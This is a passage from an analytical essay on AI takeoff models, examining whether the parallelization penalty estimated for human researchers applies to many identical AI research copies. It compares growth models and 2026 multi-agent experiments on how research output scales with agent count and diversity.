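λ applies to total output, so it reduces the value of faster work and of more workers equally. In this model, an extra copy's usefulness depends mainly on the range of tasks it can do. Within a task that AI can do, each additional copy adds the same amount of labor, and Tadepalli treats doing the task better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply. But the tasks depend on each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so copies are of limited use while some tasks still need people.

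The following figures come from putting example values into Tadepalli's formula for research capacity. Each figure is capacity relative to that of the same human researchers without AI, before the model applies λ.

| AI labor for each unit of human labor | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

When AI can do half the tasks, going from 10 to 100 units of AI labor adds only 27% to research capacity. When it can do 90% of them, the same increase multiplies capacity about sixfold. With a λ of 0.6, these gains in capacity speed up research by factors of 1.16 and 3. Adding copies can therefore help less than expected for reasons unrelated to duplication or similarity, and fitting a single exponent to this model's output would give a different λ at each stage of automation.

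A model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty is at the opposite extreme. It compares research to picking apples. According to Tadepalli, AI in this model can reach apples up to a certain height, and AI labor is so abundant that its quantity isn't a constraint. Another copy of the same AI would then add nothing, because none of the copies can reach the remaining apples.

Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious about the shape of the equation. They note that economists usually treat the effect of research effort on progress as a constant exponent, but they don't make that assumption, so the tenth copy could add a lot and the millionth almost nothing. They also say it isn't obvious how AI capabilities, human researchers and experiments combine, partly because nobody understands well how humans and AI systems differ.

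To put numbers into the model, however, they need simpler assumptions. They measure the AI workforce as a number of effective researchers:

N = K · C^γ

K is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and C is their capability. K has no exponent, so doubling the number of copies doubles the number of effective researchers. The exponent γ on C sets the trade-off between the researchers' quality and quantity, and older research on training and running AI models implies a value of 0.15 to 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues define C so that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies it by about 2.7. At these values of γ, a one-point gain has the same effect as running 16% to 35% more copies.

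Cunningham and colleagues then combine the effective researchers with human staff and experiments. They assume that a company divides its budget among the three so that an extra dollar spent on any of them adds the same amount of research effort. Under that assumption, a 1% increase in one of them raises total research effort by a percentage equal to its share of the budget. If running AI researchers took up 10% of the budget, doubling their number would raise research effort by about 7%.

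So in this model the budget share accounts for much of the discount on parallel research that λ represents in other models. There is almost no public data on this share, and it may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the index. In this model, the gain per point is γ multiplied by the budget share. To reach the threshold, running AI researchers would have to account for about half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15.

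Cunningham and colleagues don't need a separate λ for the final step from research effort to progress. They estimate the returns from two growth rates, as Tadepalli does, and get a value of about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. They also assume that AI and human research effort act on existing technology in the same way, which lets them apply human data to AI. In a note from METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's economists describe the calibration as very loose and meant as a first draft. They are least certain about how more capable models affect the rate of algorithmic progress.

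### More than one field of research

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the growth model to several fields, where progress in one can speed up research in another. Better software can speed up research on computer chips, for example, and vice versa. Economic growth also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite in the equations.

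Instead of a single r, this model uses a table of numbers that measure how strongly progress in each field affects the others. Cunningham and colleagues explain that progress accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is greater than 1.

A made-up example with two fields shows how this changes the role of λ. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.9% and hardware progress by 0.2%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.2%. Each field would slow down by itself, because 0.9 and 0.8 are both below 1. But the largest eigenvalue for the two together is 1.06, so the combined system accelerates.

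For software alone, the first of these numbers is 1 − β + λα. With Forethought's values it is 1.05, and it would drop to 0.9 if λ were 0.3 instead of 0.6. A penalty severe enough to stop a software intelligence explosion might therefore not stop a broader one, though the broader one would take longer because companies would have to build factories and earn money. The condition for explosive growth is the same whether a field is full of varied researchers or full of copies.

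### What γ means in *Rebooting the Singularity*

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also use a parameter called γ in *Rebooting the Singularity*, but it has a different meaning from the γ of Cunningham and colleagues. It links growth in AI capacity, meaning computing power combined with software quality, to growth in research effort:

research effort = constant · (AI capacity)^γ

The default value of γ is 1, so doubling AI capacity doubles research effort. If γ were 0.5, capacity would have to quadruple to double research effort.

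γ determines how much research effort a company gets from its AI systems, and λ then determines how much progress it gets from that effort. In a model that used both, the exponents would multiply, so a γ of 0.8 and a λ of 0.6 would give a combined exponent of 0.48, before any allowance for experiments.

γ is the closest that any of these models comes to having a place for a diversity discount. If additional copies contribute less because they share the same ideas, someone could represent this with a γ below 1 and leave the human estimate of λ alone. But γ would also be below 1 if, for example, AI systems needed ever more computing power for each improvement in their work. A fitted γ would combine these effects, much as a λ fitted to human data combines duplication with talent dilution. Kirk-Giannini has said that γ = 1 isn't true by definition, though he expects the real value to be close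 to 1 for AI with human-like flexibility, which his critics dispute.

### The models compared

Trammell says models of technological development are missing a parameter for the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work. All the models here allow for diminishing returns in some form, but none has a term for how similar the researchers are.

| Model | What the penalty applies to | Value | Explicit term for sameness |
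|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model, 2023 | Research input | 0.7 | No |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Cumulative research input, as part of r | No separate value needed; r is 1 to 4 | No |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025, from Forethought | Research input in the law of motion; headcount in the speed-up formula | λ = 0.6; p = 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6 | No |
| Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison, 2025 | Headcount | 0.4, as a harsh case in the discussion | No |
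| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Coding labor, and separately computing power for experiments | About 0.5 for coding and 0.65 for computing power | No |
| *Rebooting the Singularity* | Conversion of AI capacity into research effort | γ = 1, which means no penalty | No, but a γ below 1 could include it |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Research within and between fields | No single value | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Total research effort | Not fixed; copies count in full before this step | No |
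| Tadepalli, 2026 | Total research output | Not fixed, but at most 1 | No |

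## Does a penalty estimated on humans cover copies that think alike?

Each of these models takes a parallelization penalty that seemed reasonable for human researchers and applies it to AI copies. The values are poorly supported even for people. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge in a footnote to Forethought's second paper that they know of no good evidence for λ. But a value measured perfectly on people could still be wrong for AI, because some of what slows a growing human field wouldn't affect copies, and copies think alike, a problem that varied people mostly avoid.

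### Which causes carry over

| Cause of diminishing returns | Growing human field | Growing workforce of copies | Penalty for copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent dilution | New recruits are less able on average | Every copy is as able as the first | Milder |
| Rising pay | Higher salaries absorb part of any extra spending | Copies draw no salary | Milder, if the human estimate counts money |
| Coordination | People need years of training and explain their work in words | Copies start with the same knowledge and can share files directly | Milder |
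| Secrecy | Rival companies unknowingly repeat each other's work | Rivals still do, but copies inside one company needn't | Same or milder |
| Similar thinking | Different training and experience limit the overlap | Copies tend to have the same ideas and miss the same errors | Harsher |
| Steps in sequence | One result determines the next experiment | One result determines the next experiment | Same |
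| Scarce equipment | Equipment usually grows along with the staff | The number of chips stays fixed | Harsher, unless the model counts computing power separately |

The simplest case is steps that must be done in sequence. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, and a company has to wait for the result whether it has a thousand people or a million AI copies.

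In a software intelligence explosion, ten times as many researchers would have to share the same chips. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. By that guess, ten times as many researchers would do only six times as much work, even if none of their work overlapped. Models that include computing power for experiments already account for this loss, so λ shouldn't include it too.

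That leaves the causes on which people disagree.

### Copies don't get worse as their number grows

A reviewer of Davidson's 2023 model argued online that its default penalty of 0.7 was much too mild and tried 0.1 instead. At 0.1, doubling the research input makes progress only 7% faster. The reviewer expected AI research to be unusually wasteful because so many companies and governments want to win the race and a boom attracts investors who know little about the field. Another participant objected that many other industries also have secretive rivals and ignorant investors.

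Davidson replied that the reviewer might be right about the penalty, but gave two reasons why evidence from humans could make it look too harsh.

The first is pay, which rises when spending on a field rises, so headcount grows proportionally less than spending. Suppose spending doubles and average pay goes up by 20%. Headcount then rises by only 67%, and an economist who measures research in dollars will find a λ of about 0.74 even if every new researcher contributes in full. Davidson had based the growth of research investment in his model on how quickly headcount could grow, so this part of the penalty didn't belong in the model.

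His second reason is talent dilution. The average researcher gets worse as a human field grows, but the average AI copy doesn't, so the penalty for AI should be milder.

Ekerdt and Wu's estimates suggest that this could matter a lot. The fall in ability they found is enough to produce a λ of about 0.62 by itself. When one effect acts on the result of another, their exponents multiply. If an economist had found a λ of 0.6 in a field with that much dilution, all the other causes together would account for an exponent of 0.97 (0.6 divided by 0.62), and an exponent of 1 means no penalty. Replacing the people with copies would then remove nearly the whole penalty.

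It is unlikely to be that simple for AI research, because nobody has measured how the ability of AI researchers changed as their field grew. The λ values in takeoff models are mostly judgments, so it's unclear how much dilution they contain. In Forethought's first paper, Eth and Davidson rely partly on an estimate from computer vision in which software doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, and they warn that the average quality of those researchers may have changed. If it fell, the true returns to research were higher than 1.4.

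Still, the argument is sound at any scale. The millionth copy is as able as the first if the company gives it as much computing power. Eth and Davidson account for this in their forecast. They estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of AI software research, and that most of them neither work on the most advanced systems nor are close to the limits of human ability. The AI workforce they imagine is equivalent to millions of top researchers.

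But when a field grows, the ability of its best researcher changes as well as the average. Chan and colleagues point out that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. A larger human population is more likely to contain one. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 randomly chosen people is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. Running 10,000 copies of a model instead of 100 doesn't produce a more talented best copy, so the company has to build a better model to get one.

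Davidson's argument also doesn't account for overlap, since a million equally able researchers could still have the same idea. He acknowledged that his penalty might still be too mild, but added that a harsh penalty would make it especially valuable to run fewer copies faster.

### Copies can share their work cheaply

Easier coordination is the other main reason to expect a milder penalty. A new human employee needs years of education and then months to learn what colleagues are doing. Trammell explains that a new AI copy can start with the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the same working context as the existing copies. It can also read their code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

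Automation would also reduce rivalry. Human researchers sometimes leave a company to found a competitor, which then keeps its results secret, and Trammell presumes that AI models won't do this. But companies that already compete would still keep secrets from each other, so their AI systems could repeat each other's work.

One participant in the discussion of Davidson's model thought copies would share knowledge so quickly that they would be closer to one giant researcher than to many separate people. This would greatly help them coordinate, but the problem is that one giant researcher has only one point of view.

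Sharing results doesn't by itself prevent duplication. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached performance milestones sooner than one working alone, but some of their work was redundant. The copies also have to divide up the work, which helps only as long as there are enough different ideas to divide.

The earlier example, in which copies choose from 50 ideas and a varied group from 1,000, makes this clearer. Suppose that everyone now checks a shared list and picks an idea that nobody else has taken:

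- Ten copies propose 10 distinct ideas, the same as ten varied people. The list removes the whole loss from sameness.
- A hundred copies propose 50, and the varied group proposes 100.
- Two hundred copies still propose 50, and the varied group proposes 200.

With 200 researchers, the loss from sameness is 75%, slightly more than the 73% without a list, because the varied group benefits more from coordinating. Easy communication therefore solves the problem for a small team but barely affects it for a large one, where the copies stop repeating each other but then run out of things to do.

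Communication also does little to reduce shared errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the mistakes. If three reviewers miss mistakes independently, fewer than 1% get past all of them, but if three copies all miss the same 20%, the second and third reviews catch nothing new. Giving the copies the same experiment logs could make this worse, because researchers who start from the same information are more likely to draw the same wrong conclusion.

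### How much sameness human data already include

Scientists in one field also think alike, because they read the same papers, learn from the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. A λ fitted to their history includes whatever duplication this caused, but it leaves out the extra overlap among AI copies, which the diversity discount accounts for.

Participants in another online discussion disagreed about whether there would be much extra overlap. One argued that each person learns from a tiny, unique part of the world's information, whereas AI copies learn from nearly the same data. Many copies might then be no more creative than a single AI able to do more work at once.

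The person who answered gave three reasons to be less worried. A million copies of one person could still get a great deal done. A model trained on the writing of billions of people might contain many of their ways of thinking. And if copies could remember what they learned, they could specialize in different problems and gradually become less alike.

The first of these is surely right, but a modeler can't use it to decide whether the million copies are worth a million researchers or a thousand. The second depends on what the copies do in practice. A model might be able to reason like a thousand different scientists and still default to the same answer in every copy. The third is the most important for a takeoff model, because copies that keep learning would have a growing pool of ideas. It also means the discount could be largest just after a company starts the copies, before they have diverged.

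### Ava and her copies

The exchange about Ava, the talented engineer, combines the arguments about ability and overlap. It began when a critic challenged the default assumption in *Rebooting the Singularity* that doubling AI capacity doubles research effort (γ = 1). The critic objected that doubling ChatGPT's thinking time doesn't make its results twice as good. By OpenAI's own figures, steady gains in accuracy require exponential increases in computing power. The critic also objected that the copies are clones.

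Kirk-Giannini answered the point about accuracy first, arguing that a company copies an AI researcher to put more researchers to work on different tasks, not to get a more accurate answer to one question. This is a good, if limited, reply, because the accuracy figures measure how much one task benefits from extra computation, not what a second researcher adds on a different task.

His thought experiment then compared *n* copies of Ava with *n* more engineers, counting both the amount and the quality of their research. He accepted that the copies wouldn't arrive with new ideas or training, but he expected them to retrain as engineers do. He thought hiring had a worse problem because the pool of talented engineers is fixed, so the more of them a company hires, the further their average talent falls below Ava's.

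The critic agreed that a couple of extra Avas would add output roughly in proportion to their number, but called a large company staffed only by Avas a "groupthink factory". They thought that science usually advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement, less often through a lone genius. Quality also matters more than the number of tasks completed, and the critic doubted that asking five ChatGPT sessions for research ideas would make the final ideas five times as good.

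Kirk-Giannini's argument about hiring, like Davidson's argument, is about average ability, whereas the critic's is about overlap between the copies. Kirk-Giannini compares the copies with the people a company could hire, who get steadily worse as it hires more, while the critic compares them with a varied team of good researchers. Both could be right about their own comparison.

They could even both be right about the same company at different sizes. Suppose that new hires never duplicate each other's ideas, but their average ability falls as fast as in Ekerdt and Wu's data, so that *n* hires do the work of *n*^0.62 Avas. Suppose also that the copies of Ava never get worse, but they all pick at random from the same 50 ideas. Counting research in ideas of Ava's quality gives:

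| Researchers | Further hires | Copies of Ava |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 17 | 43 |
| 500 | 47 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 50 |

In teams of 10 or 100, the copies are more than twice as productive as the hires. The two groups are about equal at 550, and in larger teams the hires, who are less able but more varied, are more productive.

This crossing point isn't a forecast, because the pool of 50 ideas is invented and Ekerdt and Wu observed a sixfold expansion, not a thousandfold one. The crossing point also assumes that the Avas never learn anything new. If they could retrain as easily as Kirk-Giannini expects, the numbers in their column would keep rising. The critic disputed that expectation in the last objection, saying that the thought experiment assumes AI will stop behaving like today's language models and start behaving like a small person inside the computer. The critic is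 right that Kirk-Giannini was reasoning about AI with human flexibility, so his argument is weaker for an AI that can do most research tasks but can't learn a new specialty on the job.

### A hundred Einsteins

Trammell remarked that a hundred Einsteins might have been slower than Einstein and Bohr. This is a stronger claim than the critic of Ava made. Every copy would be as clever as Einstein, so average ability can't explain the difference.

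Duplicated effort alone couldn't cause this. If 99 Einsteins only repeated the first one's work, the group would still be as fast as one Einstein. For the hundred to lose to a pair, Bohr must have contributed something that more Einsteins would have been slow to find. The history makes this plausible. Einstein helped found quantum theory, but he never accepted that chance was a basic feature of nature. Bohr defended that idea and spent years answering Einstein's objections.

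If this is right, the loss occurs even with a few copies, since two Einsteins lack Bohr's point of view just as a hundred do. The critic's concession that the first few Avas would be worth their full number would then hold only for work Ava already knows how to approach.

The example is just a thought experiment about one famous problem, and Trammell says only that the Einsteins "might" have taken longer. A hundred Einsteins with separate careers would probably have come to disagree about some things. Much of AI research also doesn't require a new view of nature, as founding quantum mechanics did. A hundred capable copies would fix a thousand known bugs, or test a thousand settings of a training program, long before any two people could. The harm from sameness should be greatest in choosing research directions, where one shared mistake can misdirect the whole workforce.

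### Why leaving λ alone is also an assumption

A modeler who starts from a λ estimated on humans therefore has reason to move it closer to 1 for the copies' constant ability and easy communication, and to lower it for their shared ideas and blind spots. Using the human value unchanged assumes that these corrections cancel out.

The two effects would have to be the same size, and that size is large. Suppose talent dilution is the only part of the human penalty that copies avoid, and that it reduces the human workforce to *n*^0.62, as before. For the human λ to remain correct, sameness would have to waste 58% of the copies' labor when their number grows 10-fold, 83% when it grows 100-fold and 93% when it grows 1,000-fold. The human λ is too harsh if the copies waste less than this and too mild if they waste more.

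The two losses also need not grow at the same rate. In the example with Ava, the exponent for the hires stays at 0.62, while the copies' output corresponds to an exponent of 0.96 for 10 researchers and 0.57 for 1,000, so the human value is right for the copies at only one workforce size.

That size depends heavily on how many different ideas the copies can reach. It is 550 researchers with a pool of 50 ideas, about 69,000 with 1,000 ideas, and nearly 3 million with 10,000. Estimates of how many AI researchers one company could run are well above all of these, so even with a fixed pool of 10,000 ideas, the human λ would penalize the largest workforces too little. But the pool might grow, because each discovery can suggest new questions. If the copies' ideas multiplied as quickly as the copies did, constant ability would remain the larger effect.

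Human history is little help in deciding between these possibilities. Bloom and colleagues measured a 23-fold growth in US researchers over decades, whereas Chan and colleagues expect that a fully automated workforce could grow 100-fold within months or years, even if efficiency improved no faster than it does now. They warn that the usual growth equations may not apply to so much research labor, because economists have checked them only against growth of a few percent a year. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents start mostly repeating each other's work.

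## How much does each additional AI agent add in experiments?

In July 2026, Trammell wrote that researchers had barely studied how well AI research can run in parallel. He proposed testing increasingly large groups of agents on a problem such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. He also proposed measuring how many more agents could do useful work with better coordination tools.

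A hundred agents might achieve less than a hundred times as much as one because they repeat each other's work, or because they use up the easy improvements in the first hour and spend the rest of the time on hard ones. The final results alone don't show which happened. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same result works better, because every group then has to make the same easy and hard improvements.

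The law of motion makes this exact. If research input R stays constant, the time needed to improve software from quality S₀ to quality S₁ is:

t = (S₁^β − S₀^β) / (β · a · R^λ)

Everything except R^λ is the same for every group, so the growing difficulty of the problem cancels out of the comparison. If each of N agents brings its own computing power, then:

λ = log(time for one agent / time for N agents) / log N

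For example, if ten agents need 3 hours to reach what one agent reaches in 12, λ is 0.6. If all the groups share the same chips, the calculation gives λα instead. The calculation works with any kind of score because it uses only the times.

A λ measured this way on copies reflects both ordinary duplicated effort and the extra loss from thinking alike. To isolate the diversity discount, the experimenter would also need groups of the same size with equally able but more varied members. Nobody has run this full experiment, but several studies from 2026 contain parts of it.

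### From one agent to eight

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, is the easiest to convert. It ran one, two, four and eight agents for 72 hours on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each agent used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro model and had its own GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models. The agents shared a pool of solutions, and a central program gave each agent one or two of these to improve or combine. The scores below are average percentile ranks among the human entrants.

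| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4, sharing solutions | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8, sharing solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, not sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

After 3 hours, eight agents that shared solutions were already ahead of where one agent was after 24. They were therefore more than eight times as fast, which makes λ greater than 1. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to the scores at all times and group sizes, and it gives the following values for eight agents:

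| Level to reach | Time for eight agents | Speed-up | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's score after 3 hours | 42 minutes | 4.3 | 0.70 |
| One agent's score after 24 hours | 2.4 hours | 9.9 | 1.10 |
| One agent's score after 72 hours | 4.3 hours | 17 | 1.35 |

λ nearly doubles across the rows, but it would be the same in every row if the law of motion described these agents. It rises because the single agent slows down much more than the group does. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think one agent tends to get stuck improving a mediocre solution, while several agents try different changes to the same solution and keep more options open.

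Groups of four and eight agents had almost the same measured scores after both 24 and 72 hours, although the formula implies that eight agents should be more than twice as fast as four. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the data are consistent with either a large benefit from adding the last four agents or no benefit at all.

The eight agents that didn't share solutions improved by only 1.2 points between hours 24 and 72 and finished about level with the single agent. These agents also started each attempt with no memory of their own earlier attempts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

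### Why one agent is a poor baseline

A λ above 1 would normally mean that researchers make each other more productive, but here λ may exceed 1 partly because a single agent wastes its time.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, compared one agent with four separate agents that split the same total budget. If λ were below 1, four agents with a quarter of the budget each should have done worse than one agent with all of it. They did better on three of the four tasks. Their average score was 21% higher on a programming contest problem and 10% higher on another optimization problem, and their code for a simulated processor needed 14% fewer cycles.

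Tan and colleagues found that agents make more cautious changes as their history grows. After spending four dollars, the single agent in the programming contest was changing only a few lines at a time. When it discarded everything except its best solution and started again, it improved by 4.5% over its next 30 attempts, compared with 1.6% when it continued with its full history. Four new agents get the benefit of a fresh start because they begin without a history.

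*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which can separate the effect of fresh starts from that of parallel work. Agents worked on a machine-learning task, classifying the nodes of a graph. The average agent scored 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. The better of two separate 6-hour attempts scored 57.6 on average.

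Two agents working side by side therefore beat one agent that spends 12 hours on a single attempt, which suggests a λ above 1. But one agent could also score 57.6 by making the same two attempts one after the other. The pair is exactly twice as fast as that agent, which gives a λ of 1.

The fourth task in Tan and colleagues' study is the closest to Trammell's proposal. The agents had to improve the training of a small language model, with five minutes for each training run. One agent and four agents reached the same average result, 0.980 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error). Both setups were making little progress by then, so the equal results are weak evidence about how fast each got there.

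Other studies of small language models don't vary the number of agents. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams worked on a model's architecture, training schedule and optimizer, and found seven improvements of quite different kinds. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested a better way to train an agent to speed up NanoGPT training, rather than a larger group of agents.

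### When agents wait for machines

In Meta's experiment, every new agent came with a new GPU. A software intelligence explosion would add agents without adding chips, so each new agent could contribute a very different amount.

*Athanor* (2026) describes AI agents that researched how to improve language models after their initial training. The agents spent 87% of about 416 agent-hours waiting for experiments to finish and only 9% working. Experiments occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available time. Even if the agents had done all their work instantly, the research would have gone only about 10% faster. More agents on the same GPUs would mostly have waited to use them, however original their ideas were, although they might have helped by choosing better experiments.

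The queue can also come from poor organization. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports on a system that ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once to write faster GPU code. About five requests were waiting for each GPU even though the GPUs were only about 13% busy, because each agent reserved a GPU while it was still preparing its code. After the developers fixed this and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many candidates per hour with the same number of GPUs and agents. Anyone who had estimated λ before the fix could have mistaken this queue for duplicated effort. The developers have not yet varied the number of agents to find the limit directly.

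Robot research also needs equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), adding agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a method that worked reliably. This measures pace, so λ can be calculated directly from the times for each group size. But that λ would reflect the effect of adding agents and robots together, and a company that could add only agents should expect a smaller gain.

### Up to a hundred agents

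Wang and colleagues' study comes closest to Trammell's experiment in size. It covers more than 8,000 agent runs on 12 tasks, including writing GPU code, proving theorems and exploiting a browser flaw. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. Each agent had 12 hours on nearly every task. Some agents worked separately, and others worked in teams that shared results on a forum. An automatic scorer picked the best solution from each group.

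| Task | One agent, average | Best of 10 separate agents | Best of 100 separate agents | One team of 10, average | Best of ten teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classification | 52.1 | 69.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Formal proofs | 3.5 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| GPU code for an attention layer | 7.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| GPU code for generating text | 0.72 | 1.77 | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.16 |

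The benefit of adding separate agents shrinks quickly. Across the 12 tasks, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 agents did. The best score from many attempts levels off even when the attempts are independent, so this pattern is not evidence of a diversity discount. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 independent attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it. In the graph task, this predicts scores of about 70 and 82, close to the 69.1 and 81.5 that Wang and colleagues measured. The best score among 100 varied researchers would level off in the same way if their scores had the same spread.

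The proof task gives a rough λ because its score measures finished work, as the percentage of gaps in a long computer-checked proof that the agents filled. A team of ten agents filled 6.6 times as many gaps as one agent did in the same time. If all the gaps were equally hard, λ would be 0.82. Allowing for the large differences between teams gives a range of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, and λ would be higher if the later gaps were harder. However, this task suits parallel work because different agents can prove different parts.

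Wang and colleagues ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 on all four. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to copying, which helps a small team spread a good idea but makes a large one settle on a single approach. In one run, an agent found a new best solution, and within ten minutes six of its eight teammates had submitted it as their own.

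Taken literally, this result would make λ negative for teams of that size. But Wang and colleagues ran at most two teams of 100 on each task. The forum also worked differently for the largest teams, listing only the 100 newest posts and any that an agent hadn't read, so the agents may have struggled to keep up with thousands of messages. Without a team of 100 varied agents for comparison, we can't tell how much of the decline came from the agents being copies.

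The results also depend on the model. With the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, small teams still outperformed separate agents on only three of eight tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored well but varied little from one run to the next, so repeating its runs added little. On some tasks, the model may have been close to the best possible score every time, so the small gain might not reflect a large diversity discount.

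### Nine agents with the same or different starting points

The best evidence on how similarity between agents affects their research comes from a study with only one group size. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's flawed answers. They scored each method by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days.

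Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results for two teams of nine agents. The agents in one team received vague but different starting directions, such as changing how much weight the training gives to each example. That team closed 97% of the gap in five days, after 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. The other team received no such directions, and its agents soon settled on similar ideas. It closed a little under 69% of the gap, almost three times as much as the human researchers.

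Wen and colleagues also sorted the agents' ideas into eleven types of method. Although the agents without assigned directions could read each other's findings on a forum, they concentrated on a few types, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. In the earlier example with 50 ideas, a shared list removed the whole loss for ten copies, but only because each copy had to choose an idea that no other copy had taken. A forum doesn't enforce that rule. The agents in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) come closer to it by claiming different approaches before they start.

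The scores of 97% and 69% don't directly give a discount, since the last few percent of the gap may be much harder to close than the first. Calculating one requires knowing when the team with different directions passed the other team's final score. If it took half as long, the nine similar agents would have done the work of 4.5 agents with different directions at a λ of 1, a loss of 50%, and of only 2.8 at a λ of 0.6, a loss of 69%. The discount is larger at the lower λ because the ordinary penalty is harsher, so doubling the pace takes more researchers.

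Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind, so luck could explain part of the difference. The directions might also have helped because they were good advice, not because they were different from each other. A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), makes this second explanation somewhat less likely. In it, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, and starting from human researchers' ideas did not improve their results. The agents were already doing well by themselves. For deception, Anthropic reports that they closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance, compared with 20% for human researchers. This study also didn't vary the number of agents or compare similar starting points with different ones.

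Both teams in Wen and colleagues' study also used the same model. Researchers with different training might have beaten both, in which case the comparison would understate the discount.

### How often copies have the same idea

Other studies measure overlap but not progress. The most useful number for a modeler would be the chance that two copies, working separately, choose the same idea. This chance is 2% in the example with 50 equally likely ideas and 0.1% for the varied group with 1,000 ideas. A modeler could use these two numbers to calculate how many different ideas each group would produce, and the difference would be a first estimate of the discount. This estimate would be correct only if the ideas were equally valuable and the pool stayed the same size.

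In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of three to seven AI agents develop research proposals on 20 topics. For each topic and group size, they ran 50 separate discussions, each ending in one proposal. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is 1 if all 50 proposals are identical and 50 if they have nothing in common. When they increased the group size from three to seven, the score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47.

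The total score therefore rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3, or 6%, while the number of agents more than doubled. The score compares the proposals of separate groups, and each group writes only one proposal however many members it has, so dividing the score by the number of members doesn't give the number of ideas per agent. This is why a takeoff model shouldn't use the exponent of 0.07 that these figures would imply if the score counted the ideas a group produces.

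The low total is more relevant, because 50 discussions produced only as much variety as about three unrelated proposals. That total depends on how a computer judges similarity, and proposals on one topic are bound to have much in common. Human experts agreed with the score 87% of the time about which of two sets was more varied, but they didn't check the number itself. Calculating a discount would also require the score for 50 proposals from equally able human groups, which the study doesn't include.

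In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), Yang, Qu and colleagues found that two varied agents could match or beat 16 identical ones on question-answering tests. If the same were true of research, 16 copies would be worth only two varied researchers, a discount of 88%.

There are good reasons not to use that figure. The agents were small models, and they voted on or debated the answer to a single question. A second agent in a vote can only correct the first, while a second researcher can work on something else. Varied agents also had a smaller advantage in some tests. On school mathematics problems, 16 identical agents got 89.7% of the answers right by voting, and 16 agents that differed only in the personas they were told to adopt got 92.1%. Two of these varied agents got 87.3%, less than the 16 identical ones.

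The best-known study of repetition in AI answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. They asked 25 models to each write 50 metaphors about time, and the answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver, according to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*. Across a larger set of open-ended requests, answers from the same model were nearly indistinguishable in almost four out of five cases. Models from different companies also gave similar answers, so mixing them may add less variety than hoped.

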